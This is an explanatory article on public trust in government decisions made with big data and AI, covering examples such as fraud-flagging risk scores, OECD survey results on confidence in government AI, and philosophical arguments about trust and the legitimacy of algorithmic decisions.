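# Public trust in government decisions made with big data and AI

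## How governments use data and AI to make decisions

Smart governance means running public services and making policy with continuously collected data, software and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a city can use software to route complaints about broken street lights to the right repair crew, a tax office can use a statistical model to pick returns to audit, and ministry staff can use a chatbot to summarise replies to a public consultation. Governments mostly want to save time and money and to serve people faster. But these tools also shift some judgement from officials to software, in matters where a mistake can cost someone their income or lead to an inspection. This raises the question of whether the public trusts such decisions, and whether it should.

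Smart governance relies on big data, meaning data sets too large, too varied or too fast-growing to process by hand. Examples include tax returns, benefit payments, emergency calls, satellite images of farmland and readings from traffic sensors. Governments have kept statistics for centuries, but a census describes a population every few years, and a person's answers don't change their pension. Smart governance uses records that change daily, and the results can directly affect how an agency treats the people in those records.

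### What AI adds to older software

Software that makes decisions is not new. In a rule-based system, a programmer writes the rule in advance, such as reducing a payment by a set amount if the household earns more than a certain limit. An official can read that rule, and a court can compare it with the statute. With machine learning, the branch of AI behind most predictive tools, staff instead supply thousands of past cases and their outcomes, and the software works out a rule that fits them. Often nobody can state that rule in a sentence.

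The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, defines AI in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, produces text and images, so governments can use it for work that has no fixed format, such as letters, case files and draft regulations.

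The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions of government* reviewed 200 government projects and found that tax and procurement offices still rely heavily on older, rule-based systems, while police forces and anti-corruption bodies make more use of machine learning.

### Four kinds of use

For questions of trust it helps to sort the uses by what the output does to the person at the other end.

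Some governments use AI to handle citizens' requests. Askur, a chatbot on Iceland's central government portal, handles 90% of the messages citizens send, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). A bad answer is annoying and sometimes harmful, but the person can usually ask again or contact a human.

Other systems select cases for inspection. Brazil's Alice continuously analyses public purchasing for signs of fraud, error or waste. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, about one for every 940 purchases. Alice affects whom auditors inspect, but it does not decide whether anyone is guilty. Whether it improves inspections is a separate empirical question.

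A system can also help decide individual claims. Sweden's public employment service uses a tool called BÄR to estimate, from a jobseeker's profile, how likely that person is to find work. The estimate guides the decision on what support to offer them.

Finally, officials use AI to prepare policy. Parlex, a British AI research assistant, searches parliamentary debates, questions and committee hearings so that civil servants can find out what members of parliament think about an idea before a minister introduces it. Any influence it has is spread thinly across everyone the policy affects, because Parlex is not used to make decisions about individuals.

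The kinds overlap at the edges. A complaints line that ranks calls by urgency handles requests and also selects who waits.

### Assisted and automated decisions

In an AI-assisted decision, an official decides after receiving a score, recommendation or draft from an AI system. For example, France's Albert, a language-model tool, drafts replies to citizens' questions for civil servants to check. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked this way. It matched data, averaged people's incomes and calculated supposed overpayments, and according to the OECD it issued 470,000 incorrect debt notices without human verification.

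Robodebt also illustrates the difference between automation and AI. The OECD acknowledges in a note that many people would say the scheme used no AI. A government can fully automate a decision with simple arithmetic, or use a sophisticated model only to give advice.

In practice, it is hard to separate AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. US federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which since 2025 has meant AI whose output serves as the principal basis for a decision or action. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, identified 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including machine-learning tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

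Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, objected to this test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler argued that high-impact systems often inform a human within a larger process, so whether the AI is the principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell". It is much easier to establish whether the AI is part of the process at all. The objection seems right. An official who sees three hundred recommendations a day and accepts nearly all of them has formally made every decision, but the outcomes would hardly differ without the official.

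### From past records to a risk score

A risk score is a number a model gives to a person, place or business to estimate how likely some event is. Suppose a benefits agency wants to find claims with errors. It starts with old claims that investigators have already checked. For each one, it lists facts available when the claim came in (household size, recent changes of address, the gap between the income reported by the claimant and by the employer) and records the outcome as 1 if the claim was wrong or 0 if it was correct.

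A program then looks for the combination of facts that best separates the ones from the zeros. In logistic regression, among the simplest methods, every fact $x$ gets a weight $w$, and the model computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Training the model means adjusting the weights and the constant $b$ until the claims that turned out wrong tend to get a high $p$ and the correct ones a low $p$. Fancier methods replace the weighted sum with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, but the inputs and the output stay the same.

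Next, the agency tests the model on old claims it held back from training, because a flexible model will look accurate on claims it has already processed. If the test goes well, the agency uses the model to score every new claim. A score of 0.30 from a well-calibrated model means that about 30 in every 100 claims with that score would turn out to be wrong, but the agency can't tell from the score which ones.

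The model is trained on the outcomes of past investigations, and investigators rarely choose their cases at random. If they checked single parents more often than couples, the files will contain more errors by single parents, and the model will reproduce the investigators' habits along with any real pattern.

The agency decides what action to take based on a claim's score. It picks a threshold, say 0.30, and sends every claim above it to an officer while paying the rest. It could also set two thresholds, sending a letter asking for documents at 0.30 and suspending payment at 0.70. Setting a threshold requires judgment, because a lower one catches more wrong claims but also inconveniences more honest people. The choice often depends on staffing. If the team can check 6,500 claims a year, the agency sets the threshold to select the 6,500 with the highest scores.

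### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Its model flags 80% of the wrong claims, but also 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flagged claims, 4,900 are false positives, or correct claims that the model flags as wrong. About three in four flagged people therefore did nothing wrong. This happens because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of the correct claims is more than 80% of the wrong ones. If 20% of all claims were wrong, the same model would flag 16,000 wrong claims and 4,000 correct ones, and four in five flags would be right.

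An agency can therefore make this model sound very good without lying. It can say that the model classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, although a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. Judging how likely a flagged claim is to be wrong requires knowing the share of all claims that are wrong as well as the model's error rates.

Of the 6,500 claims the model flags, 1,600 are wrong, about twelve times the 130 or so that the same number of random checks would find. The flags are useful for deciding which claims to inspect, but they are poor grounds for accusing anyone, because the other 4,900 claims are correct. The harm from these false positives depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. If an officer phones to ask for a payslip, 4,900 people lose ten minutes. If the payment stops automatically, 4,900 households go without money they are entitled to until they can prove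 the mistake.

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but lets more wrong claims through. If the stricter setting catches 50% of the wrong claims and flags only 1% of the correct ones, the agency gets 1,000 correct flags and 980 false ones, but it misses 1,000 wrong claims instead of 400.

### How far the practice has spread

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reviews 200 cases across 11 functions of government, from tax to the courts, and 45 of them concern the design and delivery of public services. The most common aim, in 57% of cases, was to automate, streamline or tailor a process or service. Nearly half were meant to improve decisions or forecasts, and a quarter to detect improper transactions or assess integrity risks. Only 4% could give citizens, businesses or civic groups tools to use for their own purposes. The OECD gathered the cases from desk research, meetings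 with officials and its own databases. It warns against generalising from them, and they show the variety of uses better than how common each use is.

An OECD survey of governments found that 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government by 2025. Germany and the United States did not take part. The share of countries using AI for internal processes had risen from 70% to 86% in two years, and the share using it for public services from 67% to 75%. Fewer used it for policymaking (36%) or for oversight of government itself (33%). Each country counts equally in these figures, whether its government has one chatbot or hundreds of AI systems.

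In the same survey, 64% of countries used generative AI for at least one purpose, most often to help officials draft text and find information. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, which is old for data on language models. In the United States, a budget official said at an event covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

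European records show the same pattern. In 2025, only 61 of the 1,343 AI projects in the European Commission's database of public-sector technology were generative. By June 2026 the database held more than 200 such cases, according to *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), by the Commission's research centre. Arias Sierra (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration*, counted 1,805 AI cases of all types in the database's March edition, so the generative share has probably risen from under 5% to about a tenth. These figures don't include civil servants' use of commercial chatbots outside official channels, which the Commission's researchers came across in interviews at eight administrations.

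The United States has the most detailed national list of government AI uses. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Brookings puts the growth over 2024 at 69%, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105%, because the two start from different totals for 2024. Neither figure measures growth in actual use very well. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting. The list omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies group everyday commercial AI products together instead of listing each use. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% of uses were still pilots or earlier. Some of the growth is surely real, since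 *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, GAO, recorded a rise from 571 to 1,110 uses between 2023 and 2024 at 11 selected agencies.

The newest AI tools in government are agents, which receive a goal and some limits from a person, then plan the steps and operate other software to reach the goal. Earlier chatbots mainly responded to each prompt. South Korea's science ministry has an in-house team building agents, the first of which searches social media and other sources for AI news and sends an analysis to the relevant agencies every morning. That task is modest, but officials from several governments think that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for keeping them safe (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026, *Governing with agentic AI*). Agents also make it harder to distinguish assisted decisions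 from automated ones, since a person may approve the goal and never see the steps that affect a particular case.

### What a survey experiment can show

Much of the evidence on how people react to all this comes from survey experiments. A survey experiment is a study that shows randomly chosen groups different descriptions and compares their answers. Imagine 2,000 people who read about a benefit claim. For half of them an official decides it, for the other half a computer does, and every other word is the same. Each person then rates the decision's fairness from 0 to 10. If the averages come out at 6.1 and 5.2, the description caused the gap of 0.9, because chance alone decided who read which version and the two groups should otherwise be alike. (With a thousand people per group and a typical spread of 2.5 points, luck would seldom produce a gap much above 0.2.)

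An ordinary survey cannot establish cause and effect. The OECD found, for instance, that people who know more about AI expect more benefit from its use in government. Knowledge may make people more optimistic, people who are already enthusiastic may read more about AI, or education may increase both knowledge and optimism.

The experiment's clarity comes from an artificial setup. Participants react to a paragraph about a stranger's claim, with none of their own rent at stake, and they may feel differently after a year of dealing with the real system. A small change of wording can shift the result, and an effect among Dutch respondents may not appear among Koreans. The experiment also does not test whether the ratings are warranted. People could rate the invented agency's model as perfectly fair because of its 94.7% accuracy, even though 4,900 of its 6,500 flags would be wrong.

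## What trust in government AI is and how surveys measure it

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an institution that could harm or fail them. For example, a claimant trusts a benefits agency when they report a pay rise and expect the agency to adjust their payment correctly. An institution is trustworthy if it has the qualities that justify relying on it, whether or not people trust it. Acceptance means supporting or tolerating a particular use of AI, which people can do without trusting whoever runs it.

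*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that writers often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. The reviewers define acceptance as willingness to use AI. This definition suits a phone chatbot better than government AI, because a benefit claimant can't switch to an agency that uses a different fraud model.

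Management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust more strictly, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Finding someone predictable is therefore not enough to trust them. If a boss always punishes anyone who brings bad news, the boss is predictable, and for that reason nobody risks bringing any. People also cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when they know that somebody will punish misconduct.

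Usage figures are weak evidence of trust. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a survey by the news outlet Futurescot of 130 Scottish public servants. AI tools were in everyday use, but trust in them averaged 4.5 out of 10. The sample is small, but YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes the same combination among the British public, half of whom use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

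### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three qualities that people perceive in the other party. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so someone may trust a tax office to check a return but not to build a website. Benevolence is the other party's wish to do good to the person relying on it, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. These qualities can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust in general, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

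A hypothetical benefits agency whose model mostly flags correct claims illustrates the difference between ability, benevolence and integrity. The agency's ability depends on how many errors it finds and how quickly its officers clear honest claimants. It could show benevolence by also searching its data for people it has underpaid. Integrity covers obeying the statute and reporting honestly. If the agency advertises its model's overall accuracy but doesn't disclose the false positives, it has an integrity problem, even if the accuracy figure is correct.

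The 1995 model describes relationships between individuals at work, and its concept of benevolence is hard to apply to a public agency. For Mayer and colleagues, benevolence involves a specific attachment, such as a mentor's to a protégé. An official with such an attachment to one claimant would be showing favouritism, so an agency's benevolence has to mean something like concern for everyone it deals with. The model also concerns perceived qualities, so it helps explain why people trust an agency but doesn't establish whether that trust is justified.

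### Well-placed trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill rejected the common claims that trust has collapsed, that there should be more of it, and that institutions should rebuild it. More trust is not good in itself, since the clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him a great deal.

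Trust is something other people give, so an institution can't rebuild it directly. But it can be trustworthy and give people usable evidence that it is. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a good reason to believe what it says about its socks.

O'Neill's list leaves out benevolence, which is probably an improvement when the institution is a government agency, because benevolence is much harder to audit than the qualities on the list. Outsiders can check error rates, compare public statements with internal records and see whether two offices treat the same case alike.

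Hardly anyone can judge a model that detects fraud. A claimant sees one letter but not the table of the model's errors. O'Neill's requirement that people get evidence they can use addresses this in principle, but someone still has to decide what evidence a layperson could use. Even good evidence can leave people uncertain. In a lecture hosted by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill observed that people don't need trust where they have guarantees or proofs, and that some trust will inevitably be misplaced.

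The foreword to the UK Government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, gives "justified trust" as the goal. A survey can measure how much people trust, but finding out whether their trust is justified requires examining the systems and the agencies. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill distinguishes whom people trust from who deserves trust, and notes that pollsters ask about the first.

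### Four cases

People may trust or distrust a government agency whether or not it uses AI carefully. Suppose two agencies use the same model to flag payments. When a payment is flagged, one agency phones the recipient to ask for a payslip, and it records how often the flags turn out to be wrong. The other stops the payment automatically and never counts its mistakes.

| | People trust the agency | People distrust the agency |
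|---|---|---|
| Careful agency | Claimants report changes and answer letters, and usually get the right payment | Some people withhold information or never claim money they are due |
| Careless agency | People assume the agency must be right and repay debts they don't owe | People check its letters and appeal, and some errors come to light |

A poll could give two trusted agencies the same score even though one of them is taking money from people who owe nothing. If the public distrusts a careless agency, a publicity campaign might raise its score but leave claimants worse off, because fewer of them would check its letters for mistakes.

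In the British Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software reported false shortfalls, and hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted. The OECD cites the scandal as an example of the serious harm that unchecked software output can cause. The software involved no AI, but it was trusted when it shouldn't have been, just as people can trust a careless agency.

Greece is a partial example of distrust persisting after a government improves. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the Greek government has strengthened its anti-corruption strategy and sharply cut waiting times for services such as new pensions, but trust in it remains low and volatile after the depression of the 2010s. The OECD suggests that perceptions may lag behind improvements. Another possible explanation is that Greeks are judging the government on other things.

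### The system, the agency and the government

The definition by Mayer and colleagues applies only to a party that people perceive as acting with a will of its own, which a risk score does not have. People can rely on a model, but benevolence and integrity are qualities of the agency that sets the threshold and decides what happens to people who score above it. A claimant could reasonably think the model is accurate but distrust the agency, or trust the staff but doubt the software. Biały and colleagues found that the literature uses "trust" for both technical reliability and confidence in institutions.

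Trust in government as a whole is a separate matter, and it varies by institution. In 2025, across the countries in the OECD survey, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, compared with 45% for the civil service, 46% for local government and 63% for the police. In France, trust in local government exceeded trust in the national government by 30 percentage points. A French resident could therefore trust the same software more when a town hall uses it than when a ministry does.

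Trust in agencies can also shift quickly with national politics. AP-NORC (2026), a US polling centre, found that 44% of Americans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, a period in which the presidency changed hands, the share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The agencies changed too, so some of the shift may be a response to their conduct, but the opposite swings suggest that many people judge agencies by who is in charge. This would probably have some effect on answers to a poll about federal AI.

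### The OECD's six expectations

The broadest evidence on government AI comes from the OECD's trust survey, which pollsters and statistical offices carried out in 33 member countries, mostly between September and November 2025. Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) reports a New Zealand sample of 2,004 people. In a random sample of that size, chance would usually shift a percentage by no more than about two points either way. The error is harder to estimate here because most of the national samples were online quota samples, in which the pollster recruits volunteers until the mix resembles the population. Online surveys also miss people who avoid the internet, so the results may somewhat overstate trust if those people are warier of AI.

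The OECD defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will act in the positive way one expects. This definition is less demanding than one based on willingness to be vulnerable, because a respondent risks nothing by stating a belief. In its survey questions on AI, the OECD asked about confidence instead of trust. Respondents considered "how government agencies could use AI in the future" and rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence that agencies would achieve six outcomes. The OECD counted 6 to 10 as confident, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as not confident.

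| Expectation of government agencies using AI | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Provide services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Reduce costs | 42% |
| Keep human oversight and final authority in critical areas | 37% |
| Treat people fairly and without bias | 35% |
| Be transparent about how and where they use AI | 34% |
| Protect personal information | 32% |

None of the six expectations had the confidence of a majority. The OECD also grouped people by how many they were confident about: 35% were confident about none, 25% about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six. The shares in the table add up to an average of about 2.2 expectations per person.

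The figures are higher for what AI might help agencies do than for how agencies would behave while using it. In the terms of the 1995 model, people seem to trust agencies' ability more than their integrity. The OECD found the same pattern across demographic groups. The gaps are modest, however, with tailored services 8 points above fairness and 11 above data protection. One-point differences, such as the one between fairness and transparency, mean very little.

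Confidence that AI will reduce costs is also an odd thing to count as optimism. Someone might be certain that AI will save the government money because they expect it to lead to the local office closing. The survey would count this person as confident on one of six items, and so more positive than someone who was confident on none.

The 35% whom the OECD labels "very skeptical" are everyone who gave no answer of 6 or above. The OECD describes them as believing that agencies will meet none of the expectations, but the group also includes anyone who chose 5 or said "don't know" on all six items. Depending on the item, between 9% and 11% of respondents said they didn't know, and adding the neutral answers brings the share to about a quarter. On human oversight, 37% were confident, 36% were not confident, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. The 35% must therefore include some people who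 have no view, but the published percentages don't show how many.

### Who is more confident

The share of people confident in none of the six varies most by age. It is 24% among those aged 18 to 29 and 41% among those aged 50 and over. It is also higher among people with little formal education (42%) than among the highly educated (28%), and higher among women (38%) than men (31%). People who feel they may face discrimination (40%) or who feel financially insecure (37%) are also more likely than average to be confident in none.

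Many of these groups also trust government less in general. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports lower trust among women, younger adults and people with little formal education. Age doesn't fit this pattern, because younger adults trust government less but are less sceptical of its AI, so doubt about government AI can't be just general distrust of government.

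Differences in how well people say they understand AI do not fully explain why older people have more doubts about it. In the OECD survey, 40% said they understood AI well enough to explain it, 50% had a general idea and 8% were not familiar with it. About three in ten of those who said they could explain it were confident in five or six expectations, compared with two in ten of those with a general idea and one in ten of the unfamiliar. When the OECD compared people with the same stated knowledge who were similar in other respects, the young were confident in 0.35 more expectations on average than the over-50s. Either unfamiliarity explains only part of older people's doubts, or people judge their own knowledge poorly.

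### Trusting individuals and trusting countries

In the OECD survey, people who trust their government tend to expect more from its AI, but this pattern doesn't hold across countries. Iceland and Norway are two of the eight member countries where a majority trusts the national government, yet more than 40% of people in each have low confidence in government AI. The share is also above 40% in Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. In Korea and Switzerland, both trust in government and expectations of its AI are relatively high.

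A made-up example shows how both patterns can hold at once. In country A, 70% of people trust the government. Of those who do, 40% are optimistic about its AI, compared with 20% of the rest. In country B, only 30% trust the government, but 60% of those who do are optimistic about its AI, compared with 40% of the rest.

| | Share who trust government | Optimistic among those who trust | Optimistic among the rest | Optimistic overall |
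|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| Country B | 30% | 60% | 40% | 46% |

In each country, people who trust the government are 20 points more likely to be optimistic. Country A is still less optimistic because something else lowers everyone's expectations there, perhaps press coverage, a past scandal or the national mood about technology. Opinions of AI products in general vary widely between countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). They are very positive in Indonesia and China and consistently among the least positive in Japan.

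The ecological fallacy is inferring the behaviour of individuals from national averages. The reverse inference, from individuals to countries, also fails. Even if trust made each Norwegian more optimistic about government AI, a government could not conclude that a high-trust country will welcome it.

### What the regression can and can't show

The OECD also used a regression to find which attitudes go with confidence in government AI. It predicts how many of the six expectations each person is confident about from a weighted sum of many characteristics. Each weight estimates how much that number differs between two people who are unlike in one characteristic but alike in everything else the model includes: sex, age, education, country, knowledge of AI, trust in government and views on other aspects of governance.

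| Comparison between otherwise similar people | Additional expectations, out of six |
|---|---|
| Expects government to regulate new technology well, against does not | 0.75 |
| Could explain AI to others, against doesn't know what it is | 0.74 |
| Expects government to balance the interests of generations, against does not | 0.40 |
| Expects the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions, against does not | 0.39 |
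| Aged 18–29, against 50 and over | 0.35 |
| Men, against women | 0.21 |
| Post-secondary education, against less than upper secondary | 0.12 |

A difference of 0.75 is large when the average is 2.2 expectations. The OECD says that views on regulation have the greatest effect on attitudes to government AI, although the effect of knowledge of AI is within 0.01 of that figure. The effect of education nearly disappears once the model accounts for the other characteristics. Much of the raw gap between education groups may therefore come from differences in knowledge of AI and confidence in government.

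An ordinary survey cannot establish that this is an "effect." People who like AI may find it easier to imagine the government regulating it well. The two questions also overlap because the regulation question gives AI as its example of a new technology. To some extent, then, the regression uses one opinion about government and AI to predict another.

A third factor, such as general faith in the people currently running the country, could produce both answers. The OECD adjusted for whether people had voted for a governing party when it analysed trust in government, but it doesn't list voting among the controls in its AI analysis. Some respondents also pick high numbers whatever the question, which would make almost any two ratings rise together.

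The greenhouse gas result makes a general attitude a more plausible explanation, because it's hard to see why expecting lower emissions would itself make anyone believe that a benefits agency will use AI fairly. The OECD suggests that both answers may reflect people's overall judgement of whether the government can handle difficult, long-term problems. If so, the regulation answer probably reflects it too.

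These findings all concern perceived regulation. A government that passed an excellent AI law wouldn't necessarily gain trust, since most people might never hear of it. A survey experiment that varied the description of the rules could test whether they affect trust.

### National polls and who pays for them

Polls on government AI differ in their sponsors as well as their questions. The consultancy BCG (2026) concluded from its own multi-country survey that governments have "a mandate to embrace AI". Nearly two-thirds of its respondents also wanted human oversight in digital services. People less satisfied with those services were more likely to say that their government was adopting AI too slowly. BCG calls this counterintuitive, but people who are fed up with a service may welcome almost any change to it. "Mandate" is a strong word for openness to trying AI, which is a form of acceptance.

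A survey by Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that 52% of respondents leaned towards requiring a public consultation before the public sector introduces AI, while 20% thought experts were better placed to decide. Most considered consultation important or essential for the health service (80%), policing and criminal justice (78%) and pensions and benefits (75%). These answers concern the terms on which people would accept AI, not how much they trust the institutions using it, since someone who trusts the health service completely could still want a consultation.

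Some poll figures are reported mainly in the trade press. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that 55% of people would prefer human-led public services even if they were slower. ICS.AI, which supplies AI to public bodies, ran the survey. An AI supplier would have little reason to invent this result, but "slower" could mean ten minutes or three months, and fewer people might prefer human-led services if the wait were months.

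### What respondents have in mind

O'Neill considers polls very bad guides to trust because they erase the distinctions people make in daily life. Asked in the abstract whether they trust fishmongers, O'Neill says, most people would reply, "To do what?" The objection is weaker against questions that name a task. In October 2026, for example, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans about a chatbot run by the federal government to answer questions about government services. The OECD's question, by contrast, specifies outcomes but not the agency or the software, so people have to imagine them.

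People often respond more favourably when surveys ask about specific uses of AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* draws on several British surveys in which people felt more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits, such as assessing cancer risk. Nesta found that 83% of participants felt positive about social workers using AI to take notes, after learning about the tool. This result doesn't show that information generally makes sceptics more supportive, because note-taking leaves the decision with the social worker. The same participants might have liked a fraud model less as they learned more about it.

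Support can be limited even when a survey question names a specific use of AI. In an earlier OECD survey on social protection, 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes would be good for users, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were unsure. Mentioning AI may itself lower confidence. In the 2025 survey, 52% expected agencies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32% expected them to protect it from unauthorised access or misuse when using AI. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure the effect of mentioning AI.

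The OECD survey also gave respondents a short explanation before the AI questions. It listed Alexa, Siri and personalised recommendations as everyday examples, noted that governments increasingly use AI, and asked respondents to consider both benefits and risks. This was a sensible attempt at balance, but respondents who had just read about Alexa may not have thought of a model that selects benefit claims for investigation.

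Many government uses of AI are invisible to the people they affect. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a British survey, covered uses already in operation, including police facial recognition and AI that assesses eligibility for welfare. The press covers facial recognition heavily and welfare assessment much less. The survey also included technologies that are not yet part of everyday life, such as robotic care assistants. Respondents have to imagine the details of these unfamiliar technologies, and of many hidden systems already in use, so one person may picture a helpful system and another an obstructive one.

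The Australian government tried to capture some of this reasoning in its study of AI and public services. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of survey results* describes a survey of a representative sample and an open "Have Your Say" survey, in which people answered in their own words. Open surveys attract people with strong views, so their percentages aren't a reliable measure of national opinion. But the written answers can show what people are worried about, which a score of 4 out of 10 does not.

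Another limitation of the OECD's question is that it measures what people expect agencies to do, which can differ from what they think of current systems. Someone may be content with the tax office's chatbot today but expect the next government to misuse AI, or may resent a current system but hope for a better one. Icelanders who have used Askur and Swedish jobseekers scored by BÄR have some experience to draw on, but the published results combine their answers with those of people who have never knowingly dealt with government AI.

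## When a decision made with AI counts as legitimate

A decision-maker is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to decide, and in the perceived sense if people believe it does. A dictator can convince most of a country that he is entitled to rule, and residents can think someone rigged a fair mayoral election. Surveys can show whether the public would tolerate a budget set by AI, but not whether an AI has the right to set one.

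Legitimacy also differs from trust. A voter whose party lost the election may expect the new finance minister to do a bad job, yet accept the minister's right to set taxes. The same voter may trust a friend's judgment on economics without thinking the friend has that right. Similarly, someone can believe every forecast a model makes and still object to officials letting the model decide.

### Input, throughput and output

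Political scientists often divide legitimacy by the stage of a decision. Input legitimacy depends on whose views enter it, through elections, public debate and other kinds of participation. Throughput legitimacy depends on how officials reach the decision, including how open the process is and whether anyone is accountable for it. Output legitimacy depends on how good the result is. Starke and Lünich's *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* credits Fritz Scharpf with distinguishing input from output in 1999 and Vivien Schmidt with adding throughput later.

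The distinction is useful for the European Union (EU) because voters directly elect only one of its main institutions, the Parliament. Defenders of the EU have therefore pointed to its results, such as the common market. AI can be defended in the same way. The Jakarta Post (2026) describes "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, as a system whose legitimacy would come from what it delivers rather than how it gained power.

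Procedural fairness means that a decision-maker hears the people affected, applies the same rules to everyone and gives reasons. It matters most to people who don't get what they want, since those who do seldom question the process. Political scientists use the term losers' consent for people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they wanted a different outcome. According to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), this consent depends more on whether the process seems fair than on the outcome alone. Democracies rely heavily on it because an election can disappoint nearly half the voters, and the state still needs them to pay their taxes. Losers also have a practical reason to accept a vote, since they can campaign against the result and may win next time.

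### The argument from good results

Some people think good results are enough to make a decision legitimate. They argue that a model should make policy decisions because it predicts the effects of policies better than officials do, and the purpose of policy is to produce better effects.

The claim about prediction is plausible where a government has a clear goal and many past cases. Starke and Lünich cite research suggesting that an algorithm could raise refugees' employment rates by 40–70% by choosing where they settle, compared with officials' placements. A national budget is harder to learn from because there is only one a year, and a country can't repeat the year with different figures to compare the results.

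The claim about what policy is for has a deeper problem, because people disagree about which effects are better. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that a new motorway will save each commuter ten minutes a day and destroy 300 homes. Someone still has to decide how to weigh the time saved against the homes lost. An engineer who writes that weighting into the model's objective has made the political choice.

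Each year, a hypothetical AI model picks the budget that voters would endorse five years later, and it is never wrong. Its standard comes from the public, so it doesn't need a theory of which effects are better. If good results are ever enough to make a decision legitimate, they should be enough in this case.

Voters' later endorsement is an unclear standard for judging a budget made with AI, because the budget changes the people who later judge it. If the model closes rural railway lines, people who depended on them may move to town or buy cars, and after five years most voters may be glad of the savings. If the model keeps the lines open, the villages may grow, and most voters may be glad of that instead. If voters would endorse either budget after living with it, the model can't use their future endorsement to choose between the two. A majority could also endorse every budget while the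 same minority lost out each time.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that being right does not confer authority, and calls the opposite inference the "expert/boss fallacy". An accountant may know better than a client how to invest the client's savings, but can't move the money without permission. By this reasoning, even if there were always exactly one budget that voters would endorse, and it treated minorities decently, identifying that budget would not confer the authority to impose it. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Results still count, since Estlund defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would.

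The best reply is that the client can leave their savings where they are, but a country needs some budget, and any way of choosing one will bind people who disagree with it. If somebody has to be overruled, it seems better to be overruled by whoever will turn out to be right. Joseph Raz's theory of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives this reply some support. Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people would better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. The imagined model seems to meet this condition. But Raz also recognised that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding correctly, and this is plausibly true of a people governing itself.

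Estlund's objection still holds in a narrower form. The model's record would be an excellent reason for voters to give it power, but would not make its rule legitimate without their authorisation. Parliaments already let unelected central bankers set interest rates. The bankers' right to do so comes from a law that parliament can repeal, however accurate their forecasts are. A model that voters had authorised and could dismiss might be legitimate in the same way.

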